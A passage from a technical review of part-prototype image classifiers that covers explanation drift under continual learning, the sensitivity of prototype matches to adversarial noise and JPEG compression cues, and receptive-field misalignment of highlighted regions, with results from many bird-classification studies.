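| Method | Task-aware: 4 / 10 / 20 tasks | Task-agnostic: 4 / 10 / 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 22.9% / 12.9% / 14.7% | 17.7% / 7.2% / 4.4% |
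| Best standard method | 45.2% / 29.4% / 22.6% | 21.9% / 9.5% / 7.2% |
| Frozen backbone | 56.0% / 53.1% / 45.2% | 30.9% / 11.5% / 7.8% |
| ICICLE | 65.4% / 60.2% / 49.7% | 35.0% / 18.5% / 9.9% |
| Joint training | 85.8% / 90.5% / 93.5% | 49.9% / 19.6% / 14.8% |

The task-aware test gets easier with more tasks because each task contains fewer species to choose from. Joint training's accuracy rises as expected, but ICICLE's falls, so forgetting must lower its accuracy by more than the easier test raises it. In one run with ten tasks, task-aware accuracy on the first 20 species fell from 92.0% to 66.6% after the second task and to 24.4% after the tenth.

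In the task-agnostic test with ten tasks, ICICLE appears to come within about a point of joint training, which scored only 19.6%. Chen and colleagues' ordinary ProtoPNet, with the same type of backbone, scored 79.2% on cropped photographs when it chose among all 200 species, so a model that can learn from all the photographs at once can do much better than the joint-training result in the table. Joint training may have scored so low because the network was not trained to make class totals from different tasks comparable.

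Freezing the backbone beat every standard continual-learning method in both tests. It also preserves the old activation maps completely, since neither the features nor the old prototypes change. But a model with a frozen backbone learns new species poorly. With four tasks, its task-aware accuracy was 80.6% on the first task and between 45.5% and 51.7% on the others. Its advantage over standard methods also depends on the model. When Rymarczyk and colleagues replaced ProtoPNet with the angle-based TesNet, LwM scored 64.8% in the task-aware test and the frozen backbone 63.7%, while ICICLE reached 74.6%.

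In the task-agnostic test, which is the closest to real use, keeping a few old photographs helps more than any of these methods. GDumb, a simple baseline, stores a small sample of every class and trains a new network on it. With ten photographs per species, it scored 48.8%, compared with ICICLE's 35.0%. Retraining from scratch therefore looks like the better option where storage is allowed, although readers will have to learn what the new network's prototypes mean.

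### Moving old prototypes along with the backbone

A method can also let the backbone change and update the stored prototypes to match. If retraining shifts every patch by (1, 1), shifting the prototypes by (1, 1) restores all the old scores. The method can learn the shift by passing each new photograph through both the old and the new backbone.

In *Two-Way Is Better Than One*, Xu and Krawczyk (2026) learn two such maps during training, one from the old feature space to the new and one back. A further loss requires a point sent through both maps to return to where it started. Their prototypes are class averages, not parts of images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using linear maps instead of small neural networks lowered final accuracy by about 4 points. This suggests that different regions of the feature space move differently, so one common shift is not enough.

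On the birds, the method scored 53.7% after ten tasks and 43.7% after twenty, while an earlier method, EFC, scored 51.0% and 46.1%. The benefit may be small because the backbone was pretrained. Xu and Krawczyk note that such a backbone usually changes slowly and so causes little drift. They measured accuracy, forgetting and the distance between stored and true class averages, but not explanations. With part-prototypes, an updated vector would no longer match the patch shown to the reader, and the network couldn't project it again without the old photographs.

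A method can also generate artificial features around the stored averages and train on them alongside the new images. In another accuracy study, *Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Xu and Krawczyk (2026) argue that features scattered evenly around an average miss the boundary with nearby classes. They place the artificial features on the line from an old average toward the closest features of a new class. If A is at (0, 0) and a feature of C is at (2, 0), an artificial feature could be at (0.6, 0), on A's side of the midpoint. These features may help the classifier, but a reader can't inspect them because they don't correspond to any photograph.

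The same paper proves that a bias toward recent classes can develop even if the feature space never changes. The theorem assumes a few stored examples for each old class and far more for each new one. As tasks accumulate, the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class for images from an old class approaches zero. Limiting drift therefore doesn't remove the need for a correction like ICICLE's.

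*Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) compares the internal features of networks trained with different methods. Strong EWC nearly froze the features but limited later learning, while LwF allowed a moderate amount of change. The study does not examine explanations shown to people.

### Adding classes to frozen foundation models

Freezing works better when the backbone is a foundation model, a general-purpose model that has already learned useful features from a very large dataset. In *Foundation Models as Class-Incremental Learners for Dermatological Image Classification*, Elkhayat, Mahmoud and colleagues (2025) added classes of skin lesions to frozen models in stages. They compared a small neural network, trained for each new group of classes, with a rule that stores one average per class and picks the class with the nearest average.

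On the largest of the three datasets, with the PanDerm backbone, the small networks scored 92.3% and the class averages 58.0%. With a Google backbone, the scores were 89.3% and 64.8%. The features evidently contained enough information to separate the classes, but classifying by distance to a single average per class did not make full use of it. A learned transformation of the PanDerm features raised the class-average score on this dataset to 80.2%, but lowered it on another dataset from 49.3% to 43.2%.

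Elkhayat and colleagues report zero forgetting for both approaches. The features can't drift, but in the example with A, B and C, an old photograph was assigned to a new class without any drift. Forgetting could be exactly zero for the class averages only if this never happened or the measure didn't count it. The study measures only accuracy and forgetting, so it can't show whether the closest average would be a convincing explanation.

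*CI-CBM* (Javadi, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2026) uses named concepts instead of prototypes. The model scores an image for concepts such as "small, forked tail" and predicts the class from those scores. The backbone is frozen, but the layer that computes the concept scores continues to learn. For each old class, the model stores only the average of its features. To imitate the missing images, it takes features from the most similar new class and shifts them to the old average. If the averages of old class A and new class C are at (0, 0) and (2, 0), an image of C at (2.5, 1) becomes an imitation of A at (0.5, 1). The imitations take their spread from C, so if A consists of two separate groups, the imitations will not reflect that.

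On the birds, Javadi and colleagues compare CI-CBM's scores of 62.2%, 65.3% and 66.1% with 4, 10 and 20 tasks to ICICLE's 35.0%, 18.5% and 9.9%. However, ICICLE's scores are accuracies after the last task, while CI-CBM's are averages over all stages, including early ones with few species to choose from. ICICLE's published results from single runs without the correction for recent classes average about 49% over all stages for 4 tasks and 31% for 10. CI-CBM is still well ahead on this measure, by about 13 points for 4 tasks and 34 for 10, instead of 27 and 47.

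With a large pretrained vision transformer, CI-CBM averaged 88.0% accuracy on the birds over ten stages, compared with 88.7% when it could keep all the old photographs, so forgetting reduced accuracy only slightly in that setting. However, Javadi and colleagues point out that the backbone was pretrained on so many images that they may already have included much of what counts as new.

### Studies that measure explanation drift

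A network can keep its accuracy while the basis for its predictions changes. *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) studies this in ordinary classifiers, using saliency maps, which mark the pixels that contributed to a prediction. Some earlier methods store the network's map with each saved photograph and penalize later changes to it. If the stored map already emphasizes background leaves, the penalty preserves that mistake.

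ICICLE may have the same weakness, because its penalty also takes its targets from the network's earlier scores. If an albatross prototype responded to the sea from the start, the penalty would discourage changes to that response, and a high overlap would still count as a success.

Elisha and colleagues use targets that do not depend on the network. A language model lists visible features of each class, such as a curved beak, and a segmentation model finds them in 1,000 saved photographs. Training then rewards the classifier for relying on those regions. On the birds, with ten tasks and a ResNet-18 backbone, accuracy after the last task was 79.7%, compared with 72.2% for RRR, a method that preserves stored maps, and 83.0% for joint training. Saliency maps overlapped with the birds' annotated outlines by 58.8%, compared with 52.6% for RRR. This overlap evaluates the explanations by whether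 the final maps fall on the bird, but does not measure how far they have moved since an earlier task. Some improvement in overlap is also unsurprising, because training directly rewards the use of regions on the bird.

*Walking the Web of Concept-Class Relationships in Incrementally Trained Interpretable Models* (2025) adds new concepts along with new classes and proposes a measure of how much the model forgets the links between concepts and classes. In ICICLE, the equivalent links are the class weights, which can't change, so only the meaning of the prototypes can drift.

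Javadi and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that accuracy can hide such drift. They tested whether each unit in CI-CBM's concept layer still responded to its intended concept, with and without a loss that keeps old concept scores stable. On a subset of ImageNet with 20 tasks, the loss raised accuracy only from 66.1% to 66.9%, but it raised the share of units whose intended concept was among the five best matches, out of 979 candidates, from 23.6% to 57.7%. Without the loss, more than three quarters of the concept labels in an explanation could have been wrong. The percentages depend on the vision-language model used to judge the matches, and a person might have judged some of them differently.

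## Noise and JPEG compression: when looking alike and scoring alike come apart

In ICICLE, explanations changed because the network kept learning. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that an explanation can also change when the network is fixed and the photograph looks the same to a person. They trained ProtoPNets on the 200 bird species with the original settings and three backbones (ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19), then altered the photographs in ways that are hard to see.

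### The condition an explanation relies on

Hoffmann and colleagues start from the premise that ProtoPNet's explanations work only if the network gives two image patches a high similarity score exactly when the patches look similar to a person.

They compare prototype explanations to the way people explain decisions to each other. If one birdwatcher points to a picture and says a bird's head looks like the one shown, this helps a second birdwatcher only if both find heads similar for the same reasons. If the network's similarity score depends on something other than what people see as similar, a reader would have to interpret the feature vectors to understand the score, and those vectors come from a backbone whose computation people can't follow.

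As stated, the condition is too weak in one respect and too strong in another. It is too weak because it requires only that the reader and the network reach the same verdict, when the argument needs them to reach it for the same reasons. Hue had no effect on the score of the spotted catbird prototype, so a reader who matched it to another green bird by its color would agree with the score for the wrong reason. The condition is too strong because a bird classifier has to give different scores to the heads of a clay-colored sparrow and a Brewer's sparrow, which look alike to most people.

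A weaker condition would keep only half of the original, requiring that patches with a high score look alike to people. Readers could then trust every match they saw, and similar-looking patches with low scores would not matter much, because the explanation doesn't show them. But a network could meet this condition and still base its scores on something invisible that the matching patches share, as happens in the JPEG experiment below.

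A more useful minimum requirement is that two versions of a photograph should get nearly the same scores if they look the same to a person. This requirement applies even if people disagree about sparrows. The scores in both experiments fail to meet even this minimum.

### Moving a match from the head to the stomach

The first experiment starts with a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that matches it in a sensible place, such as a head prototype on the bird's head. An optimization procedure then searches for noise that lowers the prototype's score on the head and raises it somewhere else, such as the stomach. It adjusts the pixels in 40 small steps and can change each color value by no more than 8 in total on a scale from 0 to 255, which is too little for a person to notice.

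In one printed example, the head prototype scored higher on the stomach of the noisy bird than on the head of the clean one. The network still classified all the noisy images correctly. ProtoPNet uses a prototype's highest score regardless of where on the image it occurs, so the class total hardly changes, and someone who monitored only accuracy would not notice that the prototype had matched the wrong body part.

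To measure how often this works, Hoffmann and colleagues took 200 random test photographs that the network classified correctly. For each, they tried to move the five prototypes with the highest scores and counted the photograph as a success if at least one moved. The success rate was 99.5% with ResNet-18 and 93.0% with ResNet-34.

This rule is easy to satisfy. The new location can be any other patch, so a match that moves from a bird's crown to its cheek counts as much as one that moves to its stomach. The new location only has to outscore the old one, and the noise also lowers the old one's score, so the new score doesn't have to be high. Only one of the five prototypes has to move. The paper doesn't report how often a single prototype moves, but with ResNet-34 the rate must be at least 18.6%, which is what it would be if exactly one prototype moved in each successful photograph. If the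 five attempts on a photograph were independent, a rate of 41% per prototype would produce the reported 93.0%, and 65% would produce 99.5%.

Finding the noise also requires access to the network's weights, and no camera would produce it by accident. The experiment therefore shows that a photograph's appearance does little to constrain the scores, but it does not measure how often explanations go wrong in ordinary use.

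### Compression as a hidden class cue

JPEG compression is much more common. It saves space by discarding fine detail, which leaves faint traces in the image. For the second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 species at random, compressed all the training photographs of those species at 20% quality, and left those of the other 100 unchanged. A dataset could end up like this if it combined photographs from different sources.

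They then tested the networks twice, once with the photographs of the same species compressed and once with the original photographs. The first column of figures gives the results for ProtoPNets trained and tested without the added compression.

| Backbone | Ordinary ProtoPNet | Half the species compressed, same compression in test | Half the species compressed, original test photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
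| ResNet-18 | 75.75% | 80.19% | 44.75% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.58% | 82.14% | 46.12% |
| VGG-19 | 76.39% | 81.08% | 49.60% |

With the compression, the networks were 2.6 to 4.7 percentage points more accurate than ordinary ProtoPNets, presumably because its traces narrow the choice from 200 species to 100. Accuracy dropped by 31 to 36 points without it.

Half the species have the same photographs in both tests, so the entire drop in accuracy comes from the other half, and the overall figures understate how large it is there. If the two halves contain equally many photographs, ResNet-18's accuracy on the affected species fell by about 71 points, from roughly 80% to about 9%.

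The explanations changed as well. For photographs from the compressed species, Hoffmann and colleagues recorded the score of the best-matching prototype and then gave the network the original version. The score dropped sharply in the printed examples. The researchers also compared the 75 highest scores for one photograph per backbone, and the top few prototypes generally differed between the two versions, which would not have happened if all scores had dropped in proportion.

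Readers can't identify this cue from the displayed patches. All the training photographs of an affected species are compressed, so projection always gives its prototypes a compressed patch. The reader sees a bird's head from the test photograph next to a similar head from a training photograph, with a high score, and concludes that the head's shape or color matters. Both pictures also contain compression traces, but nothing draws attention to them, whereas the colored patches in the skin-lesion photographs were easy to see.

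Hoffmann and colleagues describe the compression as almost unrecognizable, but they didn't test this with viewers, and 20% is a strong setting. Some people might notice the difference side by side, but they would still see the same bird with the same head, so the visible difference wouldn't explain the large drop in the score.

Compression has also accidentally become a class cue. *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) describes this problem in GenImage, a dataset for training detectors of AI-generated images, where the real photographs are compressed and the generated images are not. When the researchers compressed the generated images, a detector trained on the dataset became considerably more likely to classify them as real. Compressing real photographs more heavily also made the detector recognize them more reliably. The same imbalance still affected results in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated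 Image Detectors?* (2026), where compression appeared to improve one detector, but half of the gain disappeared once all images had the same encoding.

### Why training allows the gap

Hoffmann and colleagues trained the backbone and the prototypes with the usual ProtoPNet loss. In the notation used earlier, it is

loss = classification error + 0.8 · Clst + 0.08 · Sep

All three terms in the formula depend only on class labels and distances between feature vectors, so training does not favor differences between two species that people can see over differences they can't.

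The loss can reward an invisible cue. Suppose a patch has a squared distance of 0.1 from its own species' prototype and 0.3 from the prototype of a similar species. The scores are 2.4 and 1.5, so the right species leads by 0.9. Now suppose that only the first species' photographs are compressed, and that the backbone adds one number to each vector, 1 for compressed patches and 0 for all others. The patch's squared distance from its own prototype is still 0.1, but its squared distance from the other rises to 1.3, which lowers that score to 0.6 and doubles the lead to 1.8. The extra number reduces the classification error and the separation cost and leaves the cluster cost unchanged, so training favors it.

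If the same photograph is uncompressed, the extra number becomes 0. The squared distances are then 1.1 and 0.3, the scores are 0.6 and 1.5, and the network predicts the wrong species.

Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Invisible Shortcuts* that networks pick up such cues, even when visible ones are available, because traces in the pixels are simpler to learn than an object's appearance.

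The faint noise works because the loss also sets no limit on how far a feature vector may move when the pixels change slightly. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) point out in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* that an unconstrained network can turn an arbitrarily small change in the image into an arbitrarily large one in feature space. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 color values, so even tiny changes can add up if they all move a score in the same direction.

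### Countermeasures and their cost

The standard defense against crafted noise is adversarial training, which adds such noise to the training images. It is designed to protect the predicted label, so Hoffmann and colleagues were unsure whether it would also stop the noise from changing the matches. It helped considerably, but it reduced accuracy.

| Backbone and training | Accuracy on clean photographs | Accuracy under noise aimed at the label | Photographs with a moved match |
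|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 75.8% | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 56.3% | 15.8% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34, standard | 79.6% | 0.0% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34, adversarial | 58.8% | 24.2% | 27.0% |

A loss of 20 points is large for a bird classifier, and the noise still moved a match in about a third of the photographs. Noise of the same strength, aimed at the label, made both standard networks misclassify every test photograph (the 0.0% entries), so the explanations in the first experiment were no more fragile than the predictions. Hoffmann and colleagues call the result for crafted noise not overly surprising. It still matters for prototype networks, because people are supposed to be able to check a prediction by looking at the matches.

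The remedy for compression reduces accuracy much less. Hoffmann and colleagues trained new networks in which every training image had a 50% chance of being compressed, so compression carried no information about the species. On the original photographs, accuracy was 76.32% with ResNet-18, 77.70% with ResNet-34 and 76.30% with VGG-19, at most 1.9 points lower than an ordinary ProtoPNet. On the test set with half the species compressed, accuracy was another 1.1 to 1.7 points lower. The top scores also became much steadier, though the problem did not disappear completely.

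This works because the researchers knew which cue to remove. Someone who doesn't know that one hospital's scanner leaves a particular trace can't randomize it. Stojnić and colleagues found that training against one kind of trace also reduced sensitivity to others, which may help with unknown traces. Combining random color changes, blurring and conversion to grayscale worked especially well with a ResNet-50. However, a network that learns to ignore color may lose information useful for identifying birds.

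Khan and colleagues try to limit directly how far feature vectors can move. A backbone is L-Lipschitz if the distance between two images' feature vectors is never more than L times the distance between the images. They prove that if the backbone is L-Lipschitz around an image, and no shift of up to ε in feature space changes the prediction, then no change of up to ε/L in the image changes it either. For example, if the prediction stays the same under any feature shift of up to 0.5 and L is 10, no change to the image of up to 0.05 can alter the label.

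The training method adds random noise to the training images and penalizes the backbone when the feature vectors move too far. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the prototype classifier was still about 52.9% accurate under crafted noise that reduced the accuracy of the unconstrained models to almost zero. The theorem doesn't guarantee this result, because the method checks the limit only for the noise it samples.

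The constraint also addresses only part of the semantic gap, because it keeps nearly identical images close together in feature space but does not keep different images apart. A backbone that gave every image the same feature vector would satisfy the constraint, yet give a gull and a sparrow the highest possible similarity score. Khan and colleagues tested whether the labels stayed the same but did not test whether the matches looked right.

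### Tests on newer networks

Tests from 2025 and 2026 mostly use milder changes than the crafted noise of 2021. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) compared ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net, each with a ResNet-50 backbone. The researchers slightly changed the images' brightness, contrast and color and added 5% noise, a light blur and JPEG compression at 90% quality, all at once. PIP-Net's matches were the most stable. ProtoPNet was more sensitive on a dataset of ten kinds of animals than on birds or cars. The researchers take this as a sign that it relies on simple features when the task is easy.

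PIP-Net's advantage probably comes from its training, which rewards the network for assigning two altered versions of the same image patch to the same prototype. The loss therefore reflects some human judgment, because researchers choose alterations that they think should not matter.

*OPAL* reports a similar ranking for random noise on the bird photographs. The stability score, on a scale up to 100, measures how reliably a prototype stays on the same labeled body part when noise is added. PIP-Net scores 89.7, OPAL 75.9, ProtoPNet 56.7 and ProtoTree 23.2. Since this noise is random, a match can evidently move even when no one has searched for a harmful pattern. Accuracy is a poor guide to stability here too. Removing two components from OPAL lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points but lowered stability by 10.8.

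The compression result also holds for newer backbones, though to very different degrees. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 of them without further training. Using feature vectors from models that learn from images paired with text, such as CLIP, a simple classifier could in some cases identify an image's JPEG setting, out of six, with more than 80% accuracy. Self-supervised models, which learn from images alone, generally retained the least of this information.

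These traces also affected which images counted as similar. When Ramos and colleagues classified photographs by their nearest neighbors in feature space, accuracy depended on whether the images with the same compression as the test photograph belonged to the right class or to the wrong ones. Prototypes learned on top of a frozen backbone can therefore still use these traces, which are already in the backbone's features.

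Stojnić and colleagues came closest to repeating the JPEG experiment at a larger scale. They trained ResNet-50 networks on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and assigned each class one of 22 compression settings. They made several versions of the dataset, varying the share of images compressed with their class's setting, and gave the rest a random one. As the share rose, accuracy increased on test images compressed in the same way and fell on the original ones. When the link between compression and class was weak, accuracy on the original images did not drop noticeably, so the half-and-half design of 2021 is an extreme case. But weak links of this kind exist in ImageNet itself, on which many prototype networks are pretrained.

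DINOv2, the self-supervised family that ComFe uses, holds up best against ordinary image damage. In *Align & Invert* (2025), its patch features for 100 ImageNet pictures stayed similar to the originals even when blurring or loss of resolution was clearly visible. *Towards Robust Semantic Correspondence* (2025) tested how well models match corresponding points in two images and found that DINOv2 kept 92.25% of its performance under adverse conditions. Neither test used noise designed to fool the model, so they don't show whether a DINOv2-based prototype network would withstand the first experiment.

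Baniecki and Biecek (2025) show in *Birds look like cars* that image parts can get a high similarity score without looking alike, even when the photograph is unaltered. They replaced the bird prototypes in ProtoViT, a prototype network built on vision transformers, with parts of car photographs. With the best of three backbones, the altered network still classified birds with 85.7% accuracy, compared with 87.2% with bird prototypes. In one explanation, a bird's eye and a car's headlight had a similarity score of 3.23 out of a possible 4.

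Ordinary training would not produce such prototypes, but the experiment shows that the network can be accurate without prototypes that make sense to a reader. Some of the pairs also share a visible feature, such as a round shape or the color orange, and Baniecki and Biecek warn that people who look for a resemblance tend to find one.

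## The highlighted region and the pixels that drive the score

In all of these experiments, people judge a match by looking at the rectangle drawn around it. This method makes sense only if the similarity score comes from the pixels inside the rectangle, but in most part-prototype networks much of the score can come from pixels outside it.

The highlighted region may not contain all the pixels that drive the score, a fault separate from the semantic gap. Suppose an explanation shows a box around a sparrow's head and a close match with a gull's head. If the score came from the two heads, the network's measure of similarity differs from the reader's. If it came partly from the branch under the sparrow, the box leaves out some of the evidence, and comparing the heads won't explain the score. Elhadri and colleagues list the two faults as separate open problems. They are easy to confuse because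 both can produce a pair of boxed patches that don't look alike. If the heads do look alike, the reader won't notice that the branch mattered.

### Why a patch depends on so much of the image

A convolutional layer computes each output from a small neighborhood in the layer below, typically 3 by 3 positions. The part of the image that can affect an output, called its receptive field, is then 3 by 3 pixels after one such layer and 5 by 5 after two. Pooling layers make the receptive field grow faster. They usually merge each 2 by 2 block into one position, so the next convolutional layer widens the field by four pixels instead of two.

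VGG-16, one of ProtoPNet's original backbones, has 13 convolutional layers and five pooling layers, the last of which outputs a 7 by 7 grid. Each cell of the grid covers only 2% of a photograph 224 pixels wide, but its receptive field is a square 212 pixels wide. Near the edges, part of that square falls outside the photograph, so the average cell depends on 52.5% of the image. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* reports the same figure for VGG-16, along with 70.4% for VGG-19 and 100% for most other backbones in earlier part-prototype models.

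ProtoPNet's display rule ignores receptive fields. It stretches the activation map to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the highest values, which assumes that the map still has the same layout as the image. Training does not enforce this, because the location of a match doesn't affect its score. If someone swapped the map's rows and columns, every prediction would stay the same, but a match in the top right corner would appear at the bottom left.

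In *Keep the Faith*, Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023) prove with a two-layer example that a network can change an image's spatial layout. Each layer's 3 by 3 filter copies its top-left input and ignores the other eight. If only the top-left pixel of a 3 by 3 image is lit, the signal moves down and to the right in each layer. It ends up in the bottom-right cell of a 2 by 2 grid, so the stretched map highlights the wrong corner of the image.

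A receptive field shows which pixels can affect a patch, not how strongly they do, so the pixels that matter most in a trained network may be more local than the receptive field suggests. In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) trained an image generator to turn feature grids back into pictures. They combined parts of the ConvNeXt feature grids of two photographs and found that each part had a very local influence on the generated picture. This supports simple stretching, although the generator's design favors this result because the generator begins by enlarging the grid in place.

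Recent papers still treat the box as the source of the score. *OPAL* describes the image patch at a prototype's best-matching position as "the exact evidence" for its contribution. The feature vector at that position determines the contribution, but the vector may contain information from anywhere in its receptive field.

### Changing the image outside the box

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, test how much the pixels outside the box matter. The test has three steps for each bird photograph:

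1. Find the prototype with the highest score and draw the smallest rectangle that contains the top 10% of its stretched activation map.
2. Search for a change to the pixels outside the rectangle that lowers this prototype's score. As in the noise attacks, the search follows the network's gradients, here for 40 steps.
3. Run the changed photograph through the network and compare the results.

If the score depended only on the pixels inside the rectangle, it would stay the same. The benchmark has four measures, all of which are better when lower:

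- Activation change is the average relative drop in the prototype's highest score. A drop from 4 to 3 counts as 25%.
- Location change is 100% minus the overlap of the old and new rectangles, calculated in the same way as for ICICLE's prototypes.
- Rank change is the average increase in the number of prototypes from wrong classes that score higher than the chosen prototype.
- Accuracy change is the drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

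The benchmark allows each color value to change by up to 0.4, which is 102 steps out of 255 if the values run from 0 to 1, or about 23 steps if they were first standardized in the usual way. Hoffmann and colleagues allowed only 8 steps. The benchmark therefore measures sensitivity to a strong, deliberate disturbance rather than the typical error of a box. A low score doesn't prove alignment, because the search may miss the most harmful change.

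Janusz and colleagues published the most recent comparison in February 2026, combining the 2023 results with those of newer models. Their ProtoTree row repeats ProtoPNet's figures except for location, so the ProtoTree row below uses the original figures from Sacha and colleagues.

| Model and backbone | Activation change | Location change | Rank change | Accuracy before and after | Drop in points |
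|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-34 | 23.70% | 24.00% | 13.50 | 76.40% → 68.20% | 8.20 |
| TesNet, ResNet-34 | 3.40% | 16.00% | 2.90 | 81.60% → 75.80% | 5.80 |
| ProtoPool, ResNet-34 | 11.20% | 31.80% | 4.50 | 80.80% → 76.00% | 4.80 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-34 | 6.5% | 27.7% | 12.7 | 82.5% → 70.4% | 12.1 |
| ProtoQuant, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 6.80% | 11.72% | 0.34 | 87.92% → 86.19% | 1.73 |
| InfoDisent, transformer | 0.11% | 0.37% | 13.66 | 83.66% → 67.21% | 16.45 |
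| ProtoViT, transformer | 2.92% | 21.68% | 1.28 | 85.40% → 82.80% | 2.60 |
| ProtoQuant, transformer | 0.07% | 20.30% | 0.23 | 85.21% → 84.86% | 0.35 |

The score of ProtoPNet's best match fell by almost a quarter, although nothing inside the highlighted box had changed. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, even though the search targeted only one of the 2,000 prototypes.

Some of the differences between models come from the backbone. When Sacha and colleagues gave ProtoPNet a VGG-16 backbone, activation change fell to 7.0% and rank change to 1.2. They attribute this to VGG's smaller receptive field, which fits the explanation above, but the two backbones also differ in other ways.

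Activation change also depends on how a model calculates its score. In ProtoPNet, an increase in squared distance from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the score by 15%. ProtoQuant's matching score stays the same if a disturbance lowers a patch's cosine similarity with every code by the same amount. Sacha and colleagues suspect that TesNet's good results come mainly from its similarity function, because the results hardly changed when they removed the model's special loss terms.

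ProtoQuant's activation change of 0.07% is therefore weaker evidence of stability than it looks. With ConvNeXt-Tiny, the change is 6.8%, twice TesNet's. ProtoQuant's small drops in accuracy are better evidence, because accuracy means the same thing in every model.

### When the measures disagree

InfoDisent has by far the lowest location change and almost the lowest activation change, so the box and score of its top prototype are practically the same before and after the disturbance. But its accuracy fell by 16.45 points, the largest drop in the table, and almost 14 more prototypes from wrong classes overtook the top one. The disturbance apparently raised other scores while leaving the targeted one almost unchanged. InfoDisent's predictions depend on every channel, so one stable prototype is only weak evidence that the prediction is stable.

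ProtoTree's activation change was also fairly low, at 6.5%, but its accuracy fell by 12.1 points. The tree structure may be the reason, since a moderate change in one score can send a photograph down a different branch.

ProtoQuant with a transformer showed the opposite pattern, in which the score and accuracy hardly changed but the location changed by 20.3%. Janusz and colleagues attribute this to the way activation maps are displayed. Another possible reason is that ProtoQuant's score can be close to 1 in several patches at once, so tiny differences determine where the box goes.

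### Training the network to rely on the boxed region

Sacha and colleagues also propose a fix. During training, the network processes each image twice, the second time with everything outside one prototype's highlighted region blacked out. An alignment loss penalizes the difference between the two activation maps. They also cover one to six random rectangles with gray or noise in half of the training images, so the network learns not to depend on any one area.

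With both changes, ProtoPNet's activation change fell from 23.7% to 1.7% and its location change from 24.0% to 8.5%. Accuracy on unaltered photographs was 76.5%, almost the same as before, and fell by only 2.5 points under the disturbance. The alignment loss lengthened training by about 40% because it requires a second pass. Random masking adds almost no training time and produced most of the improvement on birds, where it lowered activation change to 5.0% by itself. But on cars, masking alone left activation change at 28.3%, compared with 28.4% with neither change.

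The repair does not suit every model. ProtoPool's activation change fell only from 11.2% to 8.4%, and ProtoTree lost 10 points of accuracy at the highest weight of the alignment loss, though none at a lower weight. The loss also uses the same stretched map as the benchmark, so it trains the network to fit the display rule. That is legitimate if the network stops using pixels outside the highlighted region, but the receptive field is as large as before, so the architecture does not guarantee this.

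### Limiting the receptive field

PixPNet, the model in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, guarantees that the region it displays for a patch contains every pixel that can affect that patch. It cuts off the backbone at an earlier layer and calculates each patch's receptive field exactly. To draw a heat map, it assigns each patch's score to its whole receptive field and keeps the highest score where fields overlap.

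The price is accuracy. These results are for full bird photographs:

| Backbone and last layer used | Average receptive field | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, fourth pooling layer | 9.7% | 75.3% |
| VGG-16, fourth pooling layer | 15.7% | 76.4% |
| VGG-19, fourth pooling layer | 22.8% | 77.1% |
| VGG-16, fifth pooling layer | 52.5% | 79.8% |
| VGG-19, fifth pooling layer | 70.4% | 80.1% |
| ResNeXt, third stage | 100% | 81.8% |

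In the first version, a patch depends on a square at most 76 pixels wide, about a third of the photograph's width. This square is small enough to show part of a bird, and the version matches the accuracy of the best single ProtoPNet of 2019 on full photographs. The most accurate version scores 6.4 points higher, but each of its patches depends on the entire image, so it does not locate parts. The paper's claim that PixPNet truly localizes object parts therefore applies only to the less accurate versions.

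The paper checks its maps by starting with an image of random pixels and restoring the photograph's pixels in the order given by the map. For VGG-13, the similarity score returned to its original value after 13.0% of the pixels were restored using the paper's map, compared with 84.1% using the stretched map.

*ProtoMask* (Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues, 2025) keeps a deep backbone but first uses a segmentation model to find separate regions in the photograph. The backbone then processes a rectangular crop around each region, so pixels outside a crop can't affect its feature vector. With a ResNet-50, ProtoMask scored 73.0% on the birds, compared with 68.6% for ProtoPNet and 74.4% for PIP-Net on photographs cropped to the bird. The researchers had not fully tuned any of the models.

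ProtoMask needs a separate backbone pass for each of the 11 crops and depends heavily on the segmentation. A different segmentation model lowered accuracy to 60.1%. Even with the better model, equivalent regions recurred in only about 9% of a class's photographs on average, so a photograph may have no wing crop to match a wing prototype.

### Attributing the score to pixels

Another approach keeps the receptive field unchanged and measures how much each pixel contributes to the score. Wolf and colleagues do this with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. In their model, ProtoPFaith, the players are pixels and the result is the distance between the prototype and its nearest patch.

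Suppose an image has two pixels, and a score is 0 with neither of them, 1 with only pixel A, 2 with only pixel B and 5 with both. Adding A first raises the score by 1, and adding it after B raises it by 3, so A's Shapley value is the average, 2. The same calculation gives B a value of 3, and the two values add up to the full score of 5. In general, for a set P of pixels, pixel i gets

ψᵢ = Σ |S|! (|P| − |S| − 1)! / |P|! · (f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S))

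where the sum runs over all sets S of other pixels, and f(S) is the network's result when a baseline value replaces every pixel outside S.

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has far too many sets of pixels to check them all, so ProtoPFaith approximates the average over them by passing means and variances through the network instead of individual images. It also drops ProtoPNet's logarithm and limits the feature values to between 0 and 1.

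Wolf and colleagues then deleted the pixels that each method ranked highest and measured how far the distance to the prototype moved from zero. It moved more than 1,000 times as far for the Shapley maps as for the stretched maps. The test favors Shapley values because they already measure the effect of removing pixels, so the size of the difference does not measure how useful the maps are to a reader.

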